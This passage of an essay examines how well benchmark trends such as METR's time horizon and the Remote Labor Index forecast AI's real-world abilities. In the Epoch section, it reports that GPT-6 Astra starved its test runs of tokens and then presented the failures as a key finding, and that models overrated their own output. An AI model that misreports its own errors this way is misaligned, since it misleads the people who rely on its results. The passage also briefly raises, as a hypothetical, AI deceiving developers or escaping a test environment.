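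The link between human time and difficulty is strong in software, but not everywhere. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak correlation on tasks that involve understanding video, and that Mertens and colleagues found human time to be a poor predictor across a broad range of paid work. In such fields, a growing time horizon could be a poor guide to which tasks AI can do. Even within one field, the measured horizon depends on who the humans were and which tasks they attempted. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which fits horizons to a well-known collection of mathematical programming puzzles, describes them as summaries specific to a benchmark, not fixed properties of a model.

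### METR's November update

METR had been cautious about this from the start. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues wrote that models could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as acting as an executive's remote assistant, and that it was "unclear how this corresponds to real-world impact".

METR's early tasks were also unusually tidy. METR rates tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an average score of 3.2 out of 16, with no task above 8. METR acknowledges that, unlike real work, its tasks have automatic scoring, a clearly defined scope and little outside context.

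In their update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues tried to close some of this gap with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The trend continued at the faster pace on work that a program can check, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Models did worse on work that required judgement. They failed to design an evaluation that METR's staff considered useful, and they graded philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America.

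A plausible reason is that developers can't easily use reinforcement learning where no program can check the answer. For example, it may take years to learn whether a new research direction was the right choice. If this is the main cause, the gap could persist or widen as developers scale up training on checkable problems. But skills learned on those problems may carry over to other work, and the higher grades METR gives to newer models' evaluation designs suggest that some do.

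AI abilities are "getting harder to measure", in the words of the update's title, partly because timing people on long tasks takes so many hours. METR's original study needed 2,529 hours of human work. About four people typically attempt each task, so 100 tasks of one working week each would take 16,000 hours, and 100 tasks of one month each would take almost 67,000, or more than 30 years of full-time work for one person. METR would also have to pay for failed attempts. With the horizon doubling every few months, models could outgrow such a suite before METR finished building it.

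METR can save money by estimating how long tasks would take people, but then the vertical axis depends partly on guesses. Experts have to grade open-ended work by hand, and their verbal grades don't yield a doubling time.

The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them. A chart that includes judgement, though less tidy, would probably be a better guide to AI's effects than a few more doublings on the old one.

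### AI on Epoch's own work

Epoch AI has tested models on jobs that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In the October round, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded each result against a rubric of what Epoch expects from an employee. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

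The models made significant mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart when asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, even though it was given many examples. Models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis.

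None of Hong's six models met the standard on any task in the November round. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on the ECI. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. But models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and rate their own output above better work by people.

A score of 65% does not mean that AI is 65% of the way to replacing an employee, partly because models may be meeting the easier requirements and partly because an employer usually needs all of them met. If a task has 20 requirements and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all 20 about 0.02% of the time.

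| Average share of requirements met | Chance that the whole task is acceptable |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 82% | 2% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Real requirements aren't independent, since one misunderstanding can cause several failures. The pattern still helps explain why a steadily rising score can have little practical effect for years and then a large one quickly. Work that meets 82% of the requirements can be useful earlier, if checking and fixing it takes less time than starting from scratch.

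The result "none of six on any task" also makes AI look less capable than it is, because Epoch drops tasks that AI has mastered. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test run this way will keep showing failure until AI can do everything on the list. Measuring how much of Epoch's work AI has taken over would require counting the removed tasks too.

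AI's results look better on a broader test of paid work. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and measures the share they complete at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 still falls short on most projects, but these are whole projects judged against professional work, and the success rate has grown more than 16-fold in 13 months.

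### Benchmark horizons and company records

Naam calculated a 33-fold gap between benchmarks and real work for OpenAI at an 80% success rate, one of the largest gaps reported. His central estimate implies a time horizon of about 12 minutes on the company's real research tasks.

However, a comparison at 80% success is fragile because some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask for an experiment that cannot work, or leave out a file that the agent needs. Naam lists this among the objections to his argument. The possible size of the effect is easy to calculate if METR's formula holds for the tasks that can be done and a model's 80% horizon is normally a fifth of its 50% horizon.

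| Share of tasks that are impossible | Factor by which the 80% horizon shrinks |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 |
| 15% | 5 |
| 19% | 32 |
| 20% | No horizon, however capable the model |

If 19% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, this alone would explain nearly all of the 33-fold gap. No figure for the true share is public, and 19% would be high, but the calculation shows that the exact ratio is not very reliable.

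The problem is much smaller at 50% success, where the same 19% would shorten the horizon by a factor of only 1.7. The success rates inside OpenAI pointed to a 50% horizon of about three hours on real research tasks, and a working week is 13 times as long. Impossible tasks can't plausibly explain all of this difference, so benchmarks probably overstate what AI can do inside a company, though by much less than Naam's largest ratios suggest.

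### Knowing the height without knowing the abilities

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superhuman AI could kill everyone, think the difficulty of predicting abilities from the line is a reason for more worry. In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that a line that has been straight for many years will often stay straight for another year or two, but they object that nobody knows what an AI at a given point on the line will be able to do. A developer can predict next year's perplexity, but has to "run the AI and find out" how well a model with that perplexity plays chess.

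This is a strong objection to forecasts based on loss, which barely changed between GPT-4o and o3 while capability scores rose steeply. Even Pachocki can't say which new abilities to expect at the level of loss he warns about.

The objection is weaker against the time horizon, which METR designed to measure something people recognise. This meant people could check Schrittwieser's eight-hour prediction. But "eight hours" still describes performance only on the task suite, and the prediction would have been little help in judging whether a model with that time horizon could deceive its developers or break out of a test environment.

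Uncertainty about what the line means can also make forecasts too cautious or too alarming. *If Anyone Builds It* presents the point at which AI could kill everyone as an unknown height on the graph. That point could be close, but the graph can't show that it is, because no one knows what its heights mean. So Yudkowsky and Soares don't use such graphs to predict when the danger will arrive, and they base their case on other arguments.

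### Tasks that are not yet on the chart

Benchmarks can also mislead by leaving out what AI will learn to do next. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, Erdil (2025) accepts extrapolation for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. He thinks it badly underestimates progress on tasks that AI can't do at all, because people imagine future AI as a better version of today's.

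His main illustration is a table that the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in *Harvard Business Review* in 2016, listing what AI could do at the time. It omits question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics. A forecaster could have been right about every item in the table and still missed most of what made AI important in 2025.

Erdil makes the same complaint about the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu starts from the 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, that language models could affect. Of these, 23% would be worth automating, or 4.6% of all tasks. Cutting the cost of a task by 15% raises its productivity by about 17.6%, and 17.6% of 4.6% is roughly 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's figure. Erdil considers this reasonable for a technology that amounts to better language models, but he objects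 that Acemoglu keeps the 20% fixed for a decade. If AI learned to do three times as many tasks, the estimate would triple with everything else unchanged.

The Remote Labor Index, introduced seven months after the essay, fits his argument well. By October 2025, AI had gone from nothing to 2.5% on the index in about three years. A straight-line forecast would have put 41% more than 40 years away, but AI reached it in 13 months.

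But Erdil chose cases in which people expected too little. There are also famous errors in the other direction, such as Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. When AI can't do a task at all, there is no data to show whether it will be able to in two years or in 50.

For such tasks, Erdil proposes reasoning from the human brain, which proves that a certain amount of computation and data is enough. Developers lack an algorithm as good as the brain's. Erdil estimates that evolution found one using at most 10^45 operations, while AI developers had used up to about 10^30. He treats every order of magnitude between those as equally likely to be the one required. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the 15 orders of magnitude, giving a 20% chance of success, which he halves to 10% to allow for errors in the model.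 He intends this figure to be conservative, since developers can also make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

The calculation has the same weakness as the Lindy rule, because it assumes an even spread across orders of magnitude out of ignorance rather than evidence. Erdil's warning about missing tasks is more convincing than his replacement for the chart.

### If the line continues for another year

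If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months until November 2027, it will reach about 400 hours, or ten working weeks. That would be strong evidence that developers had not yet reached a ceiling on software tasks with clear instructions and automatic grading. A company with many such tasks could expect to hand over to AI projects that now take a programmer that long, provided it could tell which ones had succeeded.

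A 50% time horizon of ten working weeks would not establish that AI was reliable. If the 80% horizon were still a fifth as long, it would be two working weeks, and METR's formula would put the 99% horizon at only about two hours. The formula is least trustworthy at such extremes, but the horizon clearly shrinks as the required success rate rises, and a hospital or a bank may care more about the 99% horizon than the 50% one.

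The line also would not show how quickly AI was improving at ordinary work, and the significance of the present gap of about 13-fold depends on that rate. If horizons on real work are also doubling every 3.6 months, the gap amounts to a delay of about 13 months, so sceptics who point to it can expect only about a year's delay. If real-work horizons double every seven months instead, the gap will pass 100-fold within two years, and the benchmark will become a steadily worse guide to what AI can do in an office.

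Naam's data point to the second possibility, but they cover only June to October, and impossible tasks could distort his measure. OpenAI now also tracks how many experiments its researchers run and how many lines of code they change. These measures are closer to consequences than a benchmark score is, although changing more code doesn't always improve it. A better test would give successive models the same sample of real tasks for several years, keeping tasks in the sample after AI masters them. People who don't know which model did the work would decide whether they would accept it.
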